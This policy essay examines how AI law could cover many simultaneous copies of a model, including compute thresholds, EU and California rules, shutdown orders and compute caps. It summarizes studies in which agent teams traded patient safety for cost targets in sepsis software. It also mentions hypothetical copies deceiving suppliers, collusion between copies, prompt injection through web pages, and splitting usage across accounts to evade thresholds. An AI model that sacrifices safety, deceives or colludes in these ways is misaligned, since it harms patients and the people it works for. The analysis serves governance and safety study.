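The size of a training run also roughly indicates how many copies of the model the same chips can run afterwards. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text, so the operations used to train a model on one token can generate about three tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, then uses the same hardware, equally efficiently, to run it:

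- In 90 days, the hardware could generate 3 × 15 trillion = 45 trillion tokens.
- Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so that is about 5.8 million tokens a second.
- If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the hardware can run about 116,000 copies at once.

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's parameter count, because a larger model needs proportionally more hardware both to train and to run. Models A and B from the earlier table were both trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each took 90 days on its own cluster, either cluster could run 116,000 copies of its model. Yet the EU's stricter tier covers model B even if only one copy is running, but not model A even if 116,000 are.

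In practice, the hardware would run fewer copies. A chip that generates text has to fetch the weights from memory again and again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. At a quarter of the training efficiency, the same hardware would run about 29,000 copies. Long texts reduce the number further, because the model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a term for this:

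operations per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × length of text so far

If model B had 120 layers and an attention width of 16,000, the basic computation would be 8 × 10^11 operations per token. With 100,000 tokens of text already in use, the added term would be 3.8 × 10^11 operations per token, an increase of nearly half. AI agents often work with texts this long because they keep a record of what they have done.

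If they run as efficiently as the training did, these copies together use as much compute every 90 days as the training used. For model B that is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so their inference compute would pass California's threshold of 10^26 after 250 days. None of this inference compute counts towards either threshold, so the model's tier is the same whether its developer runs one copy or 116,000.

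### More copies, or more compute for each

Ord calls the number of copies a developer can run at once "a key parameter for AI governance", because it affects how much impact a new model can have on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used for training could run "millions" of copies. The calculation above would give a million copies if each wrote about 6 tokens a second instead of 50.

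An operator can also use the hardware to run fewer copies with more compute for each task. Ord points out that if every task takes 100 times as much inference, the hardware can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once, so the 116,000 copies become 1,160. By his rule of thumb, each of these would perform like a model trained with about 25 times as much compute, at least on problems that benefit from long reasoning. For model B, that is equivalent to training with about 9 × 10^26 operations.

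The operator can choose between these arrangements for each task. It might run 116,000 copies to answer customers during the day and 1,160 to look for flaws in a computer system at night. Counting copies would make the night's work look a hundred times smaller, although it could be more dangerous.

The need for chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Training model B in 90 days takes about 11,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent of top speed, and at the lower efficiency each chip supports about 2.5 copies. A criminal group with 800 chips could run about 2,000 copies, or 20 if each task took 100 times the compute. Ord argues that this makes models that rely on heavy inference less valuable to steal and less dangerous to publish. The limit matters much less if the thief is a government, which may have plenty of chips.

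### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The problem is whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down and produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. About 88 hours after the first agent started, the agents proved that the equations can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the agents ran on a model that was still in training and not available to the public.

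OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how copies worked together. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and let agents within a group message each other. The agents could also run code and read a stored version of the internet. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. Partway through, it switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

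The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Each agent averaged roughly 41 tokens a second and a message about every 20 minutes, though these figures are approximate because the number of agents changed during the work. A single copy writing at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to write as much.

This run would have added little to the model's compute total even under a rule that counted inference as well as training. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if each token used a trillion parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly a fortieth of the EU threshold and less than 0.3 percent of California's. Reading all the messages and notes would add to the number of operations.

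A large company could afford the work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would have cost $6.5 million at that price.

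The mathematics problem was harmless, and OpenAI reports that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. But the same method of dividing a problem among groups and pooling their results would suit a search for weaknesses in software. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with one copy, or 100, given the same total number of tokens, so the run shows what a large group can do but not how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model.

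### Does the duty to assess risk already cover scale?

Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that the threshold only determines which models belong to the tier. Once a model is in the tier, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a proper assessment has to consider how many copies will run and what they will do together. Much of the legal text supports this answer.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". It mentions a model's autonomy, its access to tools, the effects of interaction, chain reactions that could affect a whole city, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves". That last phrase refers to a model replicating itself, not to a company deliberately starting 100,000 copies. The references to reach and interaction describe the company's decision better, but a recital can't create a duty.

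The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is binding. As quoted in *Article 51*, it covers risks that companies using a model can spread "at scale across the value chain". A dangerous flaw in one set of weights used in thousands of products fits this well. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If someone used 50,000 copies to overwhelm a government office with plausible but false applications, and a much weaker model could write the same applications, the provider could argue that the danger comes from the number of applications rather than from advanced capabilities, and so isn't a systemic risk under the Act.

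The Code of Practice deals with scale more directly. It lists possible sources of systemic risk that a provider must consider, including:

- scalability, with running in parallel as an example;
- access to computing power and to tools, including other AI systems;
- the number of business users and end users;
- interactions with other AI models and systems, and a tendency to collude or come into conflict with them.

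Providers must also consider the computing resources they can reasonably foresee being available when the model runs. They may also have to update the model report if the model gets new tools or more inference compute. A provider that planned to run 10,000 cooperating agents but assessed only a single chatbot wouldn't be following the Code. *Beyond Training* describes the EU regime as "silent" on inference, which is true of the threshold but not of the Code.

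Even so, the Code requires providers only to consider scale, not to measure or limit it. A provider must describe its model's past and expected use, but needn't report how many copies are running or how much compute they use. The Code also requires providers to define their risk levels by what a model can do, and makes other criteria optional. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, a provider's framework can therefore require stronger safeguards when the model gets better at hacking without requiring them when the number of copies grows from 1,000 to 100,000.

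The Code's wording also leaves some gaps. An increase in inference compute can be a reason to update the report if it changes what the model can do. This clearly covers a model that thinks for longer about each task, but it is less clear whether it covers more copies each doing the same work as before. The Code also refers to collusion with "other" AI models or systems. Copies of the same weights are legally the same model, so a provider could argue that collusion between them isn't covered. A provider shouldn't rely on that argument, because the list of risk sources isn't exhaustive and the signatories have agreed to interpret the Code according to its purpose. But the Code doesn't specifically require a test of many copies working together.

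The assessment also depends on the tier's threshold. The provider of model A has none of these duties, however many copies it runs, unless the European Commission designates the model. The Commission has described its thinking on regulating AI agents as "only preliminary", so more specific guidance may follow.

### Harm spread over many small events

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk makes scale harder to take into account because the deaths and injuries, or the loss of more than $1 billion, must come from "a single incident". Most of the law's duties depend on this definition.

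Many copies can cause a single incident. If 10,000 of them attack an electricity network together and do $2 billion of damage, the attack meets the law's test. The earlier example of 3,000 thefts might not meet it, because the thefts were unrelated. It is harder to say whether separate harms count as one incident when they have a common cause. Suppose 2,000 companies each run a copy of the same model to negotiate with suppliers. Because of a flaw in the weights the copies share, each one deceives a different supplier into paying $600,000 that it doesn't owe. The losses total $1.2 billion and come from a single flaw, but there are 2,000 deceptions and 2,000 victims.

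The state could argue that this is one incident because it has a common cause. American courts often use similar reasoning when an insurance policy limits what the insurer must pay for each "occurrence". The developer could reply that an incident normally means one event, and that SB 1047, by contrast, referred to a "series" of attacks. The developer's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

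If the developer is right, SB 53 does not require it to plan for or report this kind of loss. The reporting category for models that deceive their developers depends on catastrophic risk, so the "single incident" test applies there too.

A reasonable argument for the test is that, without it, a popular model could pass $1 billion simply because millions of people use it, and a law about catastrophes would end up covering ordinary fraud. Each supplier can already sue, and the police can investigate each theft. But suppliers and police see only their own cases. The developer that hosts the copies is best placed to notice that all 2,000 thefts have the same cause, and California doesn't require it to look.

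The EU's rules are better suited to this kind of harm. The definition of systemic risk doesn't require a single event. Under the Code, a provider may combine similar serious incidents in one report. The report must include any patterns the provider has detected, such as combined data on near misses. But each loss must still be serious enough to count as an incident, so thousands of very small thefts could go unreported in the EU too.

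### Does testing one copy predict how a group behaves?

Researchers have directly compared how models behave in groups and alone, and in several settings the groups behaved worse. Testing one copy may therefore not be enough to assess many copies running together.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profits, based on real US enforcement cases in which a company had broken the law to reach the same goal. The teams produced better business results but followed the model's rules of conduct less closely. With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a seven-point scale.

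Some of this difference arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on without it. But when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. Human raters also found a gap when they assessed 74 of the proposals without knowing the source of each.

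A follow-up paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95 percent would raise the average to at least $1,445. The test measured which goal they gave up.

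The table compares software written by a team of agents with software written by a single agent. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

| Anthropic model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 59 percentage points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | about 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | about 35 points lower |
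| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that an operator can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, and that a team that does well on one task won't necessarily do well on the next. They attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Each programmer agent kept to its own part of the software, and agents that noticed a danger often left it for someone else to fix.

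Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them. So teams with the same weights produced safer or more dangerous software depending on how the operator organised them.

These experiments are limited because the teams were small, the tasks forced a choice between safety and money, and several of the researchers work for Anthropic, whose models they mainly tested. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way.

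Research on larger groups suggests the same, but its tasks are further from real work. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026) had three leading models write strategies for games in which players gain by exploiting a shared resource, then let successful strategies spread by imitation. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and left everyone worse off, although the models differed considerably. Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that when agents had to agree on a name, a population could come to favour one name even though each agent had shown no preference when tested alone. This happened with Meta's Llama 3.1 but not equally with all models.

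However, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites recent work that successfully predicts what a population of agents will do from careful measurements of one agent. Researchers can rarely measure exactly how a person responds to other people, but they can put an AI agent in the same situation as often as they like. The paper applies this approach to how information spreads through a network, where the mathematics is already well developed.

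*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) used 9,455 published records of agents changing their opinions. Information about an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next move in all 16 settings examined. It also improved group forecasts overall, but not under all conditions. Better predictions of individual agents didn't always give a better prediction of the group's average opinion. In a simulation, each predicted agent reacts to other predicted agents, so small errors can build up.

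These findings are compatible. A test of one copy can help predict how a group will behave if it measures how the copy responds to others, and if the group interacts in a simple way that researchers understand. The usual safety test, in which one copy answers questions or works alone, doesn't measure those responses. For a team with different roles, shared files and a complicated task, the safest course at present is to test the team itself.

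The EU has a basis for expecting this because the Code requires tests to match a model's expected use. Such testing is practical for a team of nine but much harder for very large groups. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a typical sepsis team about 30 times to get reliable results. Doing the same with a group as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would cost about $195 million at the price Willison used.

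## What kinds of rule would reach many copies at once?

Lawmakers could attach duties to the company that develops a model, to the number of people who use it, or to the amount of inference compute its copies use. They could also limit how much computing power a developer uses for certain work, or let a government order copies to stop. All of these rules work best on copies that run on the developer's own servers and would have little effect on copies made from weights that anyone can download.

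| Rule | Trigger | Copies a customer hosts | Copies of public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the company | Yearly spending on AI research | Only through the developer's contracts | Only the decision to publish |
| Duties based on reach | Number of users | Yes, if customers report their use | Hardly, because nobody counts the users |
| Duties based on inference | Compute used to run copies | Yes, through cloud companies | Only on rented chips |
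| Limits on compute | How a developer divides its computing power | No | No |
| Orders to stop | An emergency | Only if the order binds customers or cloud companies | Only on rented chips |

### Rules on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for regulating large developers instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They thought five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

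Several of their arguments concern dangers that no single model creates. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was trained with too little compute to cross a threshold. Or a developer might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker one that has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, but letting the agent consult the other model could be dangerous. Some risks, such as a spy stealing an important algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, don't come from a model's properties.

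They compare AI with banking and medicine. Manufacturers rarely do anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law mostly regulates the bank. AI is closer to banking in this respect because a developer that hosts its model can change the tools, filters and number of copies at any time.

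A company-level law could therefore cover copies that the compute thresholds miss. If the developer of model A spent $2 billion a year on AI research, the law could require it to assess all 116,000 copies of the model together, even though the model is below the EU threshold. The spending trigger alone wouldn't create that requirement, because Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A legislature would still have to write scale into the duties.

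Their disclosure proposal would help with this. A company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Nobody would have to decide whether an altered model counts as a new one. Moving from 1,000 separate chatbots to 10,000 cooperating agents could count as a major decision even if the weights stayed the same.

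The approach is much weaker once the copies leave the company. A bank that runs 10,000 copies under licence spends little or nothing on developing general-purpose models, so the law wouldn't cover it. The law could make the developer put reporting and shutdown terms in the bank's contract. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the law could govern the decision to publish but not what happens afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most widely used systems to remain largely under the control of frontier companies, and if they're right, this gap is tolerable for a while. They concede that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to that. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier AI, rather than strictly control who can possess models, because such controls would threaten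 personal liberty and might not work.

A developer could also try to avoid the law by splitting its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields, for example by treating banks under common control as one group. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

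Choosing the amount is harder. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company that spent $900 million on computing could train a model with about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, thirteen times California's threshold, and remain exempt. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar amount would exempt even larger models. A lower amount, such as the $100 million in Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would help, but it would also cover more companies.

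SB 53 already goes partway towards regulating companies. A company comes under the law by training one frontier model, and the largest developers, identified by a revenue test, have heavier duties. Before the law passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such combinations as a possible "intermediate step" towards a company-based trigger. But most of SB 53's risk duties still concern frontier models. A large developer that runs 100,000 copies of model B, which is below the state's threshold, doesn't have to include them in its assessments.

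### Rules on reach

Under Annex XIII, the European Commission considers how many users a model has when deciding whether to put it in the stricter tier, but no number of users puts it there automatically. A rule on reach would set a threshold, like the one EU law already sets for online platforms at 45 million monthly users.

A rule that reaches many copies at once would cover models that are widely used but not especially capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, companies and public agencies rely on, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker could hide instructions in web pages to trick the system's copies into revealing private data or acting against their users. Systems across the economy could then fail together, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

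Popularity is a poor sign of danger, though, and a rule based on it could burden a harmless translation tool because many people use it. The best answer is to keep the duties light and aim them at harms that grow with use. For example, a developer that hosts the copies could be required to look for patterns among small failures and report them together, which would fill the gap in California's law for losses spread over thousands of victims. Requiring expensive tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons would need a justification other than popularity.

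A developer that hosts its own model would need little effort to comply with the rule, because its billing records already show how many customers it has. Customers who host copies themselves would have to report their use, which could reveal a good deal about their business.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to count. A count of users or customers would miss many copies, because a developer that runs 40,000 agents on its own research has no outside users, and a bank with 1,000 copies is one customer. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem would have added almost nothing to such a count. Counting tasks or tokens would measure the bank's use better, but a rule based on that would be close to a rule on inference.

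A rule based on a model's reach also takes effect late, because a model has no users before release. A legislature could ask developers to forecast how many users a model will have, but they are much better at predicting the size of a training run than the popularity of a product.

### Rules on inference

A rule on inference would apply to whoever runs a model and would depend on how much computing power they use to run it. It could cover internal research and a single customer running thousands of copies.

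Suppose a law required developers and cloud companies to identify any customer that used more than 10^23 operations of inference in a week. If each copy ran at 50 tokens a second, 10,000 copies of model B would use about 2.4 × 10^23 operations and exceed the threshold. One copy would use about 2.4 × 10^19. But 10,000 copies of the smaller model A would use only about 4 × 10^22 and stay below the threshold.

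A customer could also split the 10,000 copies of model B evenly among 100 accounts, each using only about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. *Beyond Training* lists this kind of evasion, where one person poses as many users, among the threats governments would have to plan for.

The paper is the most useful guide here to what governments could do now. Ansari rates each of his 20 measures by how close the technology is to use:

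- **Currently deployable**: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
- **Near-term**: the technology exists but needs two to three years of further work.
- **Requires research**: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- **Speculative**: the measure exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen measures get the top rating, which means that a large provider has the necessary technology, not that a regulator could rely on the result. Ansari took his evidence from four commercial vendors and did the ratings himself. A second person re-rated seven of the measures, agreed on five and rated the other two one step lower. One of those two was monitoring a model's written reasoning, which is among the best-known proposals for supervising AI agents.

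Even a measure with the top rating can fail if the company running the model is dishonest, for example by claiming to run one model while running another. The ratings also don't cover copies on people's own computers. A developer can compress a capable model until it runs on consumer hardware, where no cloud company sees it running.

Cloud companies are the obvious place to apply a rule on inference. *Beyond Training* cites earlier proposals that cloud companies check customers' identities, keep records and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Such checks are simpler for training, because few customers rent enough computing power to train a large model, and they book it for weeks. Inference arrives as a constant stream of small requests, many sent by other software, so it is much harder to tell which requests belong to the same project.

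Supervising inference would also intrude more on people's privacy than supervising training, because inspectors may see what users ask a model about their health or their employer, not just information about the developer. Collecting only the total number of operations would avoid much of this, but regulators then couldn't distinguish a bank answering 10 million customers from a group searching for ways to break into the bank. That limitation might be acceptable for a first filter, as it is for training compute.

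Ord objected to counting inference because the same weights could be above a threshold one day and below it the next. This is a serious problem for a law that classifies models, but it matters less for a law that regulates operators. The duty would apply to the large job and end with it, and the model's status wouldn't change.

### Orders to stop running models

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the copies and derivatives they controlled. If a developer ran 60,000 copies of a covered model, licensed another 10,000 to a bank and published the weights, it would have had to be able to shut down only the 60,000 it ran itself.

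The limit was fair to developers, since a company can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. It also meant the duty would have worked best where the developer already had the most control.

California returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws and told agencies to speed up the auditing laws SB 813 and AB 1405. The Government Operations Agency prepared the review with four outside experts, among them the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. The recommendations have three main parts:

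- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

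Each part goes well beyond SB 53, which lets companies choose their own safeguards and gives the state no power to stop a model. The scope is less clear, because the announcement mentions standards for "all AI developers" but oversight of "powerful AI models". A bill would have to specify whether it covers a start-up with one small model.

The announcement doesn't specify whether an emergency order would bind customers who host their own copies. The order would need to bind them if the danger came from the weights themselves. It might also have to bind cloud companies, which can cut off rented chips even when the developer can't access them. No order would reliably reach copies on private hardware or in another country.

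The state can't order a shutdown until it knows about the emergency, so fast reporting matters too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took only about 88 hours. The recommendation on reporting is therefore as important as the power to stop models.

A shutdown can itself do harm. If a hospital, a payment company and 2,000 shops run copies of the same model, an order aimed at one group of attackers could interrupt all of them. A mistaken order could cost innocent businesses a lot of money in a day. As a safeguard, the law could let a court review the order quickly, as ARI (2026), an advocacy group's plan for a federal law, proposes for emergency orders. The law could also allow narrower orders, such as cutting the copies' internet access or suspending one customer.

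The proposals have political support, but the Legislature has not yet passed them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Wolffe reported in early December that Newsom also planned an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, though legislators had not yet passed them (*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

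Congress has considered similar powers. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a bill from Representative Ted Lieu under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three newer federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

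### Limits on a developer's compute

State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would regulate how the largest developers divide their computing power. His office's announcement of 4 December 2026, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, presents the bill as a way to keep safety in step with rapidly growing capabilities. Becker formally introduced it on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which also sets out the main provisions. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of the bill's sponsors.

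Large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, showing how much of their compute goes to reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could set compute limits, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research. Before doing any of this, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

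Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to regulating copies as a group. A cluster the size of Meta's could run about 40,000 agents on model B. If the office limited AI-driven research to 20 percent of the cluster's compute, the developer could use only about 8,000 of them for that work. The limit would apply whether the agents all ran the same weights or ten different models, regardless of how much compute each model had taken to train.

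But a cap on a share of compute doesn't fix the number of copies. If the developer doubled its chips, the same 20 percent would allow 16,000 agents. If it switched to model A, which needs less than a fifth of the computation per token, the original cluster could run about 46,000 agents within the cap. Better algorithms would raise the number again. The quarterly adjustments are presumably meant to deal with such changes, though each adjustment would require a new judgement from an office that mainly handles disasters.

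Officials would also have to decide which work belongs in which category. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a new model may be reducing risk, but what it finds may also help the developer build a more capable one. Developers would have good reason to label as much work as possible "risk mitigation". Independent verifiers could check the number of operations fairly easily, but they would have a harder time establishing the purpose of the work.

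The bill's critics can say that it would slow useful research before anyone has shown that automated research is dangerous. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think tank report, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that less is understood about how much this would speed up capabilities or what risks it would bring. It still concludes that some preparation is warranted. This is a stronger case for the monthly reports than for an immediate cap. The reports would give the state figures it doesn't currently receive, and the office could keep the power to set limits in reserve.

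California would also have trouble acting alone. A developer could move some of its work to data centres outside the state and challenge California's authority over them. Competitors that do no business in California would face no limit.

### What a model-level trigger does better

The compute threshold still has an advantage over each of these rules. Unlike a rule based on company spending, it covers a dangerous model from a developer that spends little. In the EU, a firm with no revenue and a $50 million budget has the same safety duties as Google if its model is in the stricter tier. A $1 billion spending test would exempt that firm.

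A training-compute threshold can impose duties before a model has any users, which a rule based on reach cannot do. This matters most for models with open weights, because a rule that applied only after 10 million downloads would take effect when up to 10 million people already had the weights.

Training compute is also easier to count than inference. A regulator can count it from one developer's records of a limited number of large jobs, without looking at anyone's conversations. A training run that occupies 16,000 chips for weeks is hard to hide, whereas a customer can spread inference over 100 accounts in an afternoon.

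Before ordering a model stopped or limiting compute, an official must decide that the danger is serious enough, often with incomplete information and serious consequences if the decision is wrong. A training-compute threshold applies automatically, and the first duties it triggers are mostly to test and report. Governments also already agree on many of these duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that many of them include safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. A developer can reuse most of its work on these requirements in other jurisdictions, but not its work to comply with a compute cap that only California imposed.

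Duties on the model can also affect copies that nobody supervises. If a developer finds during evaluation that its model will help design a pathogen, it can remove the relevant data and retrain the model. Every copy of the new weights, including stolen and downloaded ones, will then lack that knowledge, though someone with enough skill and data may be able to restore it. A spending test, a user count or a shutdown order would not affect those copies unless it had led the developer to change the weights before they were made.
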